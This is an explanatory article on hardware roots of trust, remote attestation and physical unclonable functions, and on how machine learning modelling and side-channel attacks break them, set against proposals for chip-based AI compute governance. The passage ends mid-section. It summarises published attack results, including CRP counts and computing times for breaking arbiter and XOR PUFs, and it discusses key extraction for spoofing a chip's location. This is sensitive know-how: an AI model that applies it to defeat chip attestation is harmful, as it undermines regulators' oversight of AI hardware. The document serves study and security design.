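# Machine learning attacks on hardware roots of trust and their consequences for chip-based compute governance

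## What a hardware root of trust does and what compute governance asks of it

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that every later security check relies on to keep a secret and behave correctly. It is usually a small block of circuitry and permanent code that holds a cryptographic key and runs before anything else on the chip. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on-chip mechanisms of this sort keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, let Google check remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and help multiplayer games to stop cheats. CNAS proposed that processors that train and run AI models also use them to prove facts about themselves to a regulator. Researchers have trained machine learning models that predict or extract the secrets behind such proofs, and how much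 damage that does depends on what each proposal needs from the chip.

The proposals belong to compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the hardware it runs on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual case for it, which is that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms because they can't be copied freely and only a handful of companies make them. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules aimed at them affect few other chips. The US government already restricts their export, but smugglers get round the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China and elsewhere "indisputable", though nobody knows its volume. To enforce a rule after the sale, a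 regulator needs information about machines thousands of kilometres away, and the people who supply it may have reason to lie.

### How a chip proves what it is

The basic tool is the digital signature. A chip holds two linked numbers, a private key $sk$ that stays secret and a public key $pk$ that anyone may know. To sign a message $m$, the chip feeds $m$ and the private key into a function that returns a signature, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone with the public key can check the signature with $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which passes only if the signature matches both the message and the key. Changing one bit of the message makes the check fail, and working out $sk$ from $pk$ would take more computation than anyone can perform. A valid signature shows only that whatever signed the message had the private key. It identifies a particular chip only if the key has never left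 the chip where the manufacturer put it.

So the key's history matters from the factory onwards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an overview for the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguish two ways of giving a device its key. The factory can generate the key on a separate machine and copy it in. The key then exists outside the chip for a while, at some point unencrypted, and somebody has to guard both the machine and the path, whether with secure silicon or with locked doors. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself and never release the private half. The worry then shifts to the public half, because an attacker who can swap it on its way to the manufacturer's records gets a key of their own certified as a genuine chip's. Either way, the manufacturer finishes by signing a certificate, a statement that this public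 key belongs to a real chip of a given model. (Some chips store no key and rebuild it at each start from a physical unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit whose response to an input depends on random manufacturing variation.)

In secure boot, the chip checks a signature rather than producing one. When the chip powers on, its permanent code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and blocks any firmware that fails. This check requires only the manufacturer's public key, which need not be secret but must be protected from overwriting. An attacker who stole every secret in the chip still could not sign new firmware, and would have to disable the check or find a flaw in firmware that the manufacturer had already signed.

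A distant party learns nothing from secure boot alone, so the chip also has to record what it started. It uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short digest that changes if the file changes at all. In a three-layer example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory takes a digest of the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. Each layer must be unable to rewrite what the layer below recorded about it.

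No component beneath the read-only code can take its digest, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. This makes the code a root of trust in the sense of Birkholz and colleagues, who apply the term to components about which the device produces no evidence. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary page of the US standards institute, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". According to the international standard behind AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, the component must always behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour.

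### One attestation, from challenge to verdict

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs, and a remote party checks that statement. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an AI chip in a foreign data centre runs an approved firmware version. A server, called the verifier, queries the chip on the regulator's behalf. The exchange has the following steps, each of which rests on a separate assumption.

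1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. Without it, the operator could record one good answer and replay it for ever. The assumption is that nobody can guess the number in advance.
2. A protected part of the chip collects the digests of the firmware, along with any other facts the verifier wants. This assumes that the firmware cannot tamper with the part that measures it, and that the measurements are true when they arrive. A signing module can work perfectly and still put its signature to corrupted data, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.
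3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together with its private key. The assumption is that this key exists in this chip and nowhere else.
4. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the signature is valid, and that the manufacturer's certificate covers the public key. This assumes that the factory certified only the keys of genuine chips, and that nobody has slipped a false manufacturer's key into the verifier's own list.
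5. The verifier compares the digests with reference values, the digests of firmware versions that the regulator accepts. The list has to be correct, and the versions on it have to be free of flaws that would let an operator take control after the measurement.
6. The verifier issues a verdict and the regulator acts on it, perhaps by sending an inspector. Here the regulator trusts the verifier, and also trusts that the chip is still in the state it reported.

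The nonce shows that the chip signed its reply after the question arrived, but the values it signed may date from start-up, hours or weeks earlier. The chip's state can also change a moment after the reply. Many processors cannot simply add a reliable timestamp, because their only clock sits outside the protected area.

The assumptions also fail in different ways. Someone can correct an out-of-date list of approved firmware, but if the private key has leaked, every later signature is still mathematically valid and the verifier sees nothing wrong. Security therefore depends heavily on where the chip keeps that key and does its signing. One common place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. Cloud companies use TEEs to let customers process data that the companies cannot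 read. TEEs often share resources such as cache memory with the rest of the processor, and attackers have exploited that sharing to get at confidential data. A separate module that does little except encrypt, decrypt and sign leaves less to attack, but less can run inside it.

### What regulators would have chips prove

The most direct use is to attest a chip's state. The chip would report which firmware it runs, or sign a count of the operations it has performed, so that a developer could show whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one such threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. CNAS stresses that the owner could let others check such claims without handing over the model or the data.

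A second use is to verify a chip's location. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours this approach and proposes combining it with a central registry of chips.

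Compute governance also needs each chip to have an identifier that cannot be moved to another chip. A registry is of little use if two chips can match the same entry. O'Gara and colleagues would also tie usage licences to a permanent device number, so that one licence could not unlock a whole warehouse of chips. A manufacturer's confirmation that a chip is genuine does not establish which chip it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network. Besides knowing that a laptop is healthy and of the right make, the company needs something specific to the device, such as its public key.

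All of these depend on the private key in step 3, and location is the clearest case. O'Gara and colleagues observe that if an owner can read a chip's key and load it onto another chip that runs the same protocol, the second chip can answer the landmark servers while the first is somewhere else. The timed reply shows where the key is, so it shows where the chip is only if no other device has the key.

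Some of this is close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. By mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might fold into the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that tracking was feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet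 Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

### When the owner is the attacker

Commercial chip security mostly protects a chip's owner from other people. A bank that buys servers with secure boot wants secure boot to work, and it will also lock the server room. In the threat model for compute governance that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the users themselves could be the attackers, with unsupervised physical access to the chip. CNAS notes that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

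The reversal has some precedent. Birkholz and colleagues note that the owner of a device must often be unable to extract its keys, as with mobile phones and login tokens. But someone who breaks into their own phone gains little, whereas a company or state that secretly evaded a limit on AI training might gain a serious economic or military advantage. Existing engineering also does not transfer directly to AI chips. Much of the research on physical attacks concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and combines several pieces of silicon in one package, and any protective enclosure has to let the heat out.

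A chip's owner can attack it in more ways than a remote attacker, who can only send messages that the chip accepts. The owner can open the package, disturb the power supply or the clock to provoke errors, record the chip's power use as it computes, and ruin a few chips to learn about the rest. Security engineers normally deal with this by trusting only the devices on their own premises. The regulator can't do that, because the chips it oversees are all on other people's premises.

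Owners also have time to attack their chips, though it is limited. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator has a working life of around three years, which limits the value of any one break if the manufacturer fixes the weakness in the next generation. But they also report that the electron microscopes and ion-beam tools attackers use to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range of protection that runs from ordinary software isolation, through TEEs, to specialised hardware that resists opening, induced faults and the measurement of power use. A regulator needs that specialised hardware against a determined owner, but may get by with less against a firm that fears being caught. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical effort.

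A cloud customer wants a TEE to keep data confidential, while a regulator mainly wants the chip's reports to be true. In practice, the regulator still depends on confidentiality, but only for the signing key, which must be kept from the chip's owner.

### Where machine learning comes in

Most of the attacks at issue use supervised learning. An attacker, or anyone else who trains such a model, starts with a set of training pairs, each an input $x_i$ and the correct output $y_i$: a photograph and the name of the animal in it, say. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training changes those numbers to make the average error

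$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. A model can do well on its training pairs by memorising them, so the figure to look for is accuracy on cases it has never seen. That figure needs a baseline. If the output is a single bit, with zeros and ones equally common, guessing scores 50%; 55% is then a faint signal, and 99% means that the model has more or less found the rule. If the output is one of 256 equally likely values, guessing scores about 0.4%, and a model that is right 3% of the time may already be useful to an attacker who can combine many observations.

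A modelling attack targets a PUF that authenticates a device directly. To check the device, a server sends it a challenge and compares the response with one recorded earlier. An attacker who has collected enough of these challenge-response pairs trains a model on them to predict how the device would answer new challenges. The attacker can then use the model to impersonate the device without extracting a key, and there may be no key to extract.

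A side channel is a physical trace that computation leaves behind, such as power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions, and a side-channel attack infers a secret from it. For example, a chip that signs a message may draw slightly different amounts of power depending on the bits it handles. In a machine learning attack, the model takes a recording of that trace as input and outputs a fragment of the key, or an intermediate value that reveals the fragment. The attacker recovers the key itself and can then sign anything in the chip's name. O'Gara and colleagues note that newer side-channel methods use machine learning to defeat established defences.

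*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026), a survey that covers PUFs among other hardware protections, lists modelling and side channels as separate threats. The distinction matters because they apply to different sets of chips. A modelling attack needs a device that authenticates itself by its raw physical responses. It does not work on a chip that answers with an ordinary digital signature, because seeing any number of past signatures does not help anyone produce the next one. Side channels are a concern for any chip that computes with a secret key, whether or not it contains a PUF.

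## How physical unclonable functions work

No two chips from the same production line are exactly alike. The factory prints the same pattern on every chip, but the impurity atoms it implants in each transistor land in slightly different numbers and places, so some transistors and wires are a little faster than others. Manufacturers try to reduce these differences, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) uses those that remain to identify the chip. Engineers call its input the challenge, its output the response, and the two together a challenge-response pair (CRP).

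The variation has to be large enough to tell chips apart. In *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) measured it on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. They loaded the same design into the same positions on each FPGA and timed a signal travelling around closed loops of logic gates. Warming a chip from 25 °C to 50 °C shifted the readings by 50,000 parts per million, enough to prevent identification. Heat slows two loops on the same chip by nearly the same proportion, so the team divided one loop's delay by the other's, which reduced the shift to 100 parts per million. These ratios differed between chips by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million. The team calculated that ten loops could distinguish 10 billion chips. That figure extrapolates from a few FPGAs and assumes Gaussian noise, which the team acknowledges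 is not quite accurate, but the differences between chips were roughly a hundred times larger than the noise.

### Unique, reliable and unpredictable

Engineers compare two responses by the share of bits in which they differ, called the fractional Hamming distance. The strings 01101001 and 01001011 differ in two places out of eight, so their distance is 25%.

Uniqueness is the average percentage of bits that differ between different chips' responses to the same challenge. The ideal is 50%, as expected for two random strings. Reliability is how closely one chip repeats its own response to a challenge, and ideally no bits differ. Unpredictability means that someone who has seen some of a chip's responses can't guess the others better than chance. It is harder to measure because it depends on how many responses they have seen and how good their prediction method is.

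A device can have some of these properties and lack the others. A serial number is unique and reliable, but anyone who has read it once can repeat it. A circuit that gives a fresh random answer every time is unpredictable but useless for identification. Karimian warns that high uniqueness or reliability does not imply resistance to modelling, and that ISO/IEC 20897, the international standard for testing PUFs, is only a baseline, to which designers should add tests against actual attacks. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is not uncommon for a design to pass the standard randomness tests and then be broken by a new learning method shortly after publication.

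### Weak PUFs: from noisy memory to a key

A weak PUF has few possible responses, sometimes only one, and the chip normally uses it internally to regenerate a secret key. "Weak" refers to the small number of challenges, not to the PUF's security.

The usual example uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside almost every processor. An SRAM cell consists of two inverters wired in a loop, which hold each other in one of two stable states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the cell is in neither state, and the first transistor to conduct tips it into one of them. Which transistor conducts first depends on tiny differences in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Holcomb (2007), in *Randomness in Integrated Circuits with Applications in Device Identification*, used the resulting pattern of zeros and ones across the cells to identify cheap radio tags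 without adding any circuitry.

Most cells settle to the same value at every power-up, but a cell whose transistors nearly match can settle to either value. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting noise in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*. They put 28 microcontroller boards, 14 each of two closely related models, in a temperature chamber. For each board, they averaged 50 readings at 25 °C into a reference pattern and compared later readings with it. The table gives the average share of bits that differed.

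| Microcontroller | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The worst single reading was 11.4% off. The team could not explain why two such similar chips behaved so differently, and concluded that a designer has to measure each memory model separately.

Noise of this size does not prevent a chip from being recognised, because a different chip's pattern would differ in about 50% of its bits. It does make the pattern unusable as a cryptographic key, which fails if even one bit is wrong. If each of 256 bits has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the whole string comes back intact about twice in a million starts.

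The remedy is an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ enough from each other that one is still recognisable after a few of its bits are flipped. Mispan, Halak and Zwolinski describe the standard procedure in *A Survey on the Susceptibility of PUFs*. In a very small example, the only codewords are 00000 and 11111, and the operation $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

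1. At enrolment, which happens once, the chip reads five cells and gets $r = 01101$. It picks a codeword at random, say $n = 11111$, and stores $h = r \oplus n = 10010$. This stored string is the helper data. The chip keeps neither $r$ nor $n$.
2. At a later start the third cell flips and the chip reads $r' = 01001$. It computes $r' \oplus h = 11011$.
3. Four of those five bits are ones, so the codeword must have been 11111. The chip computes $h \oplus 11111 = 01101$ and has its original reading back.

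Someone who steals the helper data learns that the reading was either 01101 or 10010 but, provided the cells don't favour one value, can't tell which. Five noisy bits therefore yield only one secret bit, which is why a PUF needs far more memory cells than its key has bits. The last step, privacy amplification, usually passes the corrected reading through a hash function to remove any remaining bias, and the output is the key. Engineers call the whole procedure a fuzzy extractor.

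The five-bit code corrects two errors, because its codewords differ in five places and a reading with two flipped bits is still closer to the right one. That isn't enough at 5% noise, because a group of five would fail about once in 860 starts, and a key built from 256 groups would fail about a quarter of the time. Designers can use a stronger code or more stable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects cells stable enough for a simple code that corrects one error. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) describes a variant that stores a set of parity checks on the reading instead of the masked codeword.

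Any error-correcting code must tolerate as many wrong bits as the chip produces in the worst conditions it will meet. Zeinzinger and colleagues enrolled 128-bit patterns at 25 °C with a tolerance of five wrong bits. They recovered the patterns easily at that temperature but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. A tolerance of eight bits worked at all three temperatures, but in the unusual construction they were testing, it increased the helper data from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes, more than a small device can hold. They concluded that conventional codes suit small devices better.

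Commercial products do much better than the toy code. Bijnens and van der Leest (2024) report average noise below about 15% between −55 °C and 150 °C in *SRAM PUF*, a technical bulletin from Synopsys, which sells the technology. They say that their codes fail to rebuild the key less than once in $10^{12}$ attempts on average, and that a 256-bit key needs only one kilobyte of SRAM, or about 32 raw bits per key bit. They also say that hundreds of millions of microcontrollers, FPGAs, smart card controllers and data-centre systems-on-chip contain SRAM PUFs. These are a vendor's figures, although Mispan and colleagues note that the chipmaker NXP has disclosed its use of an SRAM PUF in security hardware. The bulletin doesn't name any data-centre chips, and that category includes much more than AI accelerators.

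The helper data need not be secret, but sources disagree on whether it needs protection from tampering. Bijnens and van der Leest state that any change to it only prevents the chip from rebuilding the key. Karimian cites work in which deliberate changes altered the decoder's behavior or weakened the key. A designer would be unwise to assume that the vendor's claim holds for every product.

Once the chip has rebuilt its key, it can sign an attestation as any other chip would, and the verifier need not know that a PUF was involved. The key exists nowhere on the chip while the power is off, so an attacker who opens an unpowered chip cannot read it. After power-on, the start-up pattern briefly sits in ordinary memory, and the firmware has to overwrite it before other software can read it. Since the raw response never leaves the chip, an outsider has no CRPs to train a model on.

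### Strong PUFs: a race between two signals

A strong PUF, the kind that authenticates a device directly, has a very large number of possible challenges. Each extra challenge bit doubles that number. The best-known design is the arbiter PUF, in which two copies of a signal race through a chain of $N$ switches.

Both copies of the signal start at the same moment, one on an upper path and one on a lower path. At stage $i$, the challenge bit $c_i$ sets the switch. If $c_i = +1$, the signals go straight on; if $c_i = -1$, they swap paths. The routes through a stage are meant to take the same time, but manufacturing variation makes their delays differ slightly, so each stage gives one signal a tiny advantage. At the end of the chain, a small circuit called the arbiter detects which signal arrived first and outputs $+1$ or $-1$.

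Let $w_i$ stand for the delay difference that stage $i$ contributes. What that difference does to the result depends on the crossings, since a lead for the upper path becomes a lead for the lower path every time the signals swap. The sign of $w_i$ therefore flips once for every $-1$ among the challenge bits from stage $i$ to the end. Multiplying those bits together keeps track of the flips, which gives the formula that Fei and colleagues use:

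$$r = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i\right), \qquad x_i = c_i \, c_{i+1} \cdots c_N$$

Suppose a toy PUF with four stages and $w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.3, 0.1)$ receives the challenge $c = (+1, -1, +1, -1)$. Calculated backwards from the last stage, the inputs to the sum are $x_4 = -1$, $x_3 = (+1)(-1) = -1$, $x_2 = (-1)(+1)(-1) = +1$ and $x_1 = +1$. The weighted sum is $0.5 - 0.2 - 0.3 - 0.1 = -0.1$, so the response is $-1$. The table also shows what happens when one bit of the challenge changes.

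| Challenge $c$ | Products $x$ | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | (+1, +1, −1, −1) | −0.1 | −1 |
| (+1, −1, +1, +1), last bit flipped | (−1, −1, +1, +1) | +0.1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1, +1, −1), first bit flipped | (−1, +1, −1, −1) | −1.1 | −1 |

The last challenge bit appears in all four products, so flipping it reverses the sign of every term. Flipping the first bit changes only one term, because that bit appears only in $x_1$. (The more realistic model in Mispan and colleagues has an extra constant weight that no challenge bit affects, so flipping the last bit would not reverse the sum exactly.) The arbiter outputs $-1$ for both $-0.1$ and $-1.1$, but the race that gave $-0.1$ was nearly a tie, and a little electrical noise could have changed the winner. Some challenges are therefore much less reliable than others on the same chip.

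Four weights determine the answers to all 16 challenges, though the behaviour can look erratic to an observer who sees only challenges and responses, because changing one bit sometimes flips the answer and sometimes has no effect. An impostor can do well without even knowing the weights. The first weight is so large that it decides the answer unless the other three all count against it, which happens only for the first two challenges in the table. The crude rule of multiplying the four challenge bits and answering with the result gets the other 14 right.

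A 64-stage arbiter PUF accepts $2^{64}$ challenges, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, but its circuit has only 65 weights, including the constant one. Designers have cited numbers of this size as a sign of strength, since recording every response at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. A modelling attack doesn't need every response. Each one gives information about the same 65 weights, so the attack collects enough responses to estimate them.

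### Enrolment and later authentication

Before a device with a strong PUF goes into use, the manufacturer or the party that will later check the device has to enrol it. In a trusted setting, they send it randomly chosen challenges and store each challenge with its response, so that a server can use them in later checks. A single-bit response would be easy to guess, so the device returns many bits. Mispan and colleagues describe a commercial radio tag containing a 64-stage arbiter PUF. The tag expands one 64-bit challenge into a series of internal challenges and returns 256 bits.

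Because the device is noisy, the server accepts any response with no more than a set number of wrong bits. This limit must be high enough to accept genuine devices but low enough to reject false ones. With 128-bit responses, a 10% error rate and a limit of 25 wrong bits, the server would reject a genuine device about once in 2,800 tries and accept a random guess about once in a trillion. But an impostor with a model of the PUF doesn't have to guess at random, and the model needs to predict only 103 of the 128 bits correctly, or about 80%, because the allowance for noise also covers the model's errors.

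The server must also discard each CRP after use, since an eavesdropper may have recorded it. Gassend and colleagues point out that the database has to stay secret and can run out, in which case the owner may have to send the device back for re-enrolment. An attacker can deliberately exhaust the database through repeated failed attempts. Digital signatures avoid these problems because the verifier holds only a public key, which it can reuse indefinitely. Strong PUFs appeal mainly to makers of devices too cheap to include the circuitry for signatures.

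### What "unclonable" meant

The idea began in 2002, when Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a token by setting tiny glass spheres in clear epoxy and shone a laser through it. The light scattered into a speckle pattern, which they reduced to a string of bits. Moving the beam slightly produced a quite different pattern. The angle and position of the laser were the challenge, and the bits were the response. MIT News reported that the positions of the spheres held about a trillion bits of data. Pappu's group argued that nobody could manufacture a second token with every sphere in the right place. They also estimated that simulating the token on a computer would take an attacker some $10^{26}$ operations.

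Gassend and colleagues, also at MIT, implemented the idea in silicon the same year. They used "physical random functions" in their title but chose the abbreviation PUF, for physical unclonable function, partly because it was easier to pronounce. They defined two separate properties. A PUF is "manufacturer resistant" if nobody, including its manufacturer, can feasibly produce two identical ones. It is "hard to characterize" if an attacker who has had the device for a while and measured many responses still learns almost nothing about the response to a new, randomly chosen challenge.

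The term "unclonable" is accurate under the first definition, and the evidence for this was good. The factory can't control the variation, so a counterfeiter would have to make and measure a huge number of chips in the hope of a match. Mispan and colleagues describe the main exception, a laboratory experiment in which researchers read out the SRAM pattern of an old microcontroller, with features of about 600 nanometres, and altered the transistors of another chip to reproduce it. They judge this uneconomic for devices of limited value. An AI chip is worth much more, but its features are also far smaller.

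The case for the second property was much weaker, as Gassend and colleagues acknowledged in their 2002 paper. They called an attacker's software model of a PUF a "virtual counterfeit" and considered model-building the most plausible attack. They also recognized that the number of physical quantities that determine a PUF's responses grows only with the size of the circuit, however many challenges it accepts. If the delays in a plain chain of switches simply added up, they wrote, an attacker could work them out from a number of measurements proportional to the chain's length.

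So they checked whether delays add up. They measured all 4,096 paths through a simple 12-stage circuit and found that an additive model was off by 5 to 30 parts per million at each step, about as much as the environmental noise that any server would have to tolerate. They conceded that such a model might break simple circuits. They hoped larger ones would resist it because errors would build up over many steps, and because extra buffers would make the two signals interfere so that the delays no longer added. The basic arbiter PUF has no such buffers, and its delays add up almost exactly as the formula predicts.

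## How learned models predict strong PUFs

Because the delays in an arbiter PUF add up, predicting its responses is an ordinary classification problem. Anyone who sees a challenge can calculate the products $x_1, \dots, x_N$ whose weighted sum determines the response. A simple spam filter works the same way, giving each word a weight and classifying a message by the total weight of its words. In both cases, the learner sees the inputs and their labels and has to find the weights.

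The four-stage toy PUF's response of $-1$ to the challenge (+1, −1, +1, −1) shows that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 - w_4$ is negative. Each further CRP adds an inequality that rules out some of the remaining possible weights. Geometrically, the weights define a flat boundary between the challenges that give +1 and those that give −1, and the inequalities narrow down where that boundary can lie. The attacker doesn't learn the actual delays this way and doesn't need them, because doubling every weight leaves every response unchanged.

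The standard tool is logistic regression. It converts the weighted sum $s$ into a probability,

$$P(r = +1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

and adjusts the weights until the recorded responses are as probable as possible. For a single chain the error has only one valley, so an adjustment that keeps going downhill can't end up in the wrong one. The choice of inputs matters a great deal, though. The same method would do badly on the raw challenge bits, because one bit can reverse many terms of the sum at once. Rührmair and Sölter (2014), in *PUF Modeling Attacks*, accordingly divide the problem in two: finding a formula for the design that leaves the chip's own delays open, and finding a learning algorithm that suits the formula.

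Researchers had modelled plain arbiter PUFs before 2010. In that year Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, also broke several designs that were supposed to be harder. They worked with simulated chips, whose delays a computer draws at random. The extended version of 2013, by Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, gives the costs. For a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF without noise, 640 CRPs and 0.01 seconds of computing gave 95% accuracy on new challenges, and 18,050 CRPs and 0.6 seconds gave 99.9%. If $M$ is the number of CRPs and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong predictions, the results roughly follow

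$$M \approx 0.5 \cdot \frac{N+1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Doubling the chain's length therefore only doubles the data an attacker needs, even though it squares the number of possible challenges. A 64-stage device that returned 256 raw response bits at each authentication would reveal enough data in three sessions to train the model with 95% accuracy.

### Designs meant to prevent this

The best-known remedy is the XOR arbiter PUF. The chip contains several arbiter chains, all of them receive the same challenge, and only the XOR of their responses leaves the chip, that is, whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, the XOR is a product. With $k$ chains, and with $x_{N+1} = 1$ to take care of the constant weight, the response is

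$$r = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} w_{j,i}\, x_i\right) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i=1}^{N+1} w_{j,i}\, x_i\right).$$

The boundary is no longer flat, and a single response reveals much less. If the product of two chains' outputs is −1, the attacker learns that the chains disagreed but not which one gave +1. An attacker who has learned three of four chains perfectly but knows nothing about the fourth will still do no better than guessing if the fourth gives +1 and −1 equally often. A learning algorithm that improves its model in small steps therefore gets little indication of progress until the model is partly right about every chain.

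It is possible to make the boundary flat again by multiplying out the brackets, but then every distinct product of inputs needs its own weight. For 64 stages, the counting formula in the 2013 paper gives 679,121 such products with four chains, about 8.3 million with five and about 83 million with six. The chip itself has only 260, 325 and 390 weights in these cases. Rührmair and colleagues fitted the few real weights directly and accepted the consequence, which is that the error now has many valleys. Training often settles in a wrong one and has to start afresh from another random guess. They estimate that the number of restarts grows as

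$$\frac{(N+1)^k}{M \cdot k!}.$$

Each extra chain adds few unknowns but, for the same number of CRPs, makes the search about ten times longer at these sizes. More CRPs mean fewer restarts, so an attacker can reduce computing time by collecting more data.

The Lightweight Secure PUF is a variant in which each chain receives a differently scrambled version of the challenge. In feed-forward arbiter PUFs, extra arbiters partway along the chain detect which signal is ahead, and their outputs, instead of challenge bits, set some of the later switches. Part of the input is therefore hidden inside the chip. A tiny change in one delay can also flip an internal arbiter's output and with it the final response, so the error changes in jumps and provides no gradient to follow.

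### From simulation to silicon

The 2010 attacks on simulated PUFs left open whether real chips behave similarly enough for the attacks to work on them. For the 2013 paper, Rührmair and colleagues collected 200,000 CRPs from each of ten arbiter PUFs on FPGAs and ten on custom-made chips (ASICs) with 45-nanometre features. They applied each challenge five times at a steady room temperature and kept the majority response. The table compares the results for 64-stage designs. The times are for one processor core, on computers the cheapest of which cost under 1,000 euros.

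| Target | Data | CRPs | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF | Simulated | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 s |
| Arbiter PUF | FPGA | 6,500 | over 99% | 0.83 s |
| Arbiter PUF | ASIC | 6,500 | over 99% | 0.76 s |
| XOR, 4 chains | Simulated | 12,000 | 99% | 3 min 42 s |
| XOR, 4 chains | FPGA | 39,000 | over 99% | 2 min 19 s |
| XOR, 4 chains | ASIC | 39,000 | over 99% | 1 min 4 s |
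| XOR, 5 chains | Simulated | 80,000 | 99% | 2 h 8 min |
| XOR, 5 chains | FPGA | 78,000 | over 99% | 39 min |
| XOR, 5 chains | ASIC | 78,000 | over 99% | 18 min |
| XOR, 6 chains | Simulated | 200,000 | 99% | 31 h |

Silicon PUFs were only slightly harder to predict. The additive formula starts to become inadequate when the attacker wants an error rate below about 1%, and the data requirement then rises faster than the formula for $M$ predicts. The attack failed on six chains in silicon, and Rührmair and colleagues estimated that it would have needed about 700,000 CRPs, more than they had collected.

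Some of the models predicted responses more reliably than the chips reproduced them under varying voltage. When the supply voltage varied by 5%, arbiter PUFs on FPGAs repeated 95.13% of their own responses and those on ASICs repeated 96.82%, whereas these models predicted over 99% of the responses recorded under steady conditions. An attacker can collect responses under stable conditions and repeat each challenge several times, while a device in use is exposed to changes in temperature and voltage.

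The team broke the other designs only in simulation. Against feed-forward PUFs it used evolution strategies, which need no gradient: the algorithm generates many random sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the recorded responses, varies them and repeats. Using 50,000 CRPs, it predicted a 64-stage PUF with eight feed-forward loops at 99.5% accuracy in 47 minutes, and a 128-stage one at 98.97% in 3 hours 15 minutes. These are the best of 40 runs on a single simulated PUF, and the times are for one run, so the total computing time was up to 40 times longer. However, an earlier silicon version with seven loops repeated only 90.16% of its own responses, so a much less accurate model would have passed for the genuine device. The longest attack, on a 128-stage Lightweight Secure PUF with five chains, took a million CRPs and 267 days on one core, though the work divides easily among many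 cores.

Noise in the attacker's training data increased the number of challenge-response pairs (CRPs) needed for an attack but did not prevent it. Rührmair and colleagues flipped a tenth of the training responses from simulated 128-stage XOR PUFs with four chains. With 200,000 CRPs, the successful runs still averaged 93.75% accuracy on clean responses. No run succeeded with 24,000 CRPs, which had been enough without noise.

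### What another chain costs the designer

If each chain makes the attacker's search ten times longer, a designer might simply add chains until the search is hopeless. The obstacle is reliability. An XOR changes whenever an odd number of its inputs change, so every chain adds its own noise to the response. If each chain independently gives the wrong bit with probability $e$, the XOR of $k$ chains is right with probability

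$$\frac{1 + (1-2e)^k}{2}.$$

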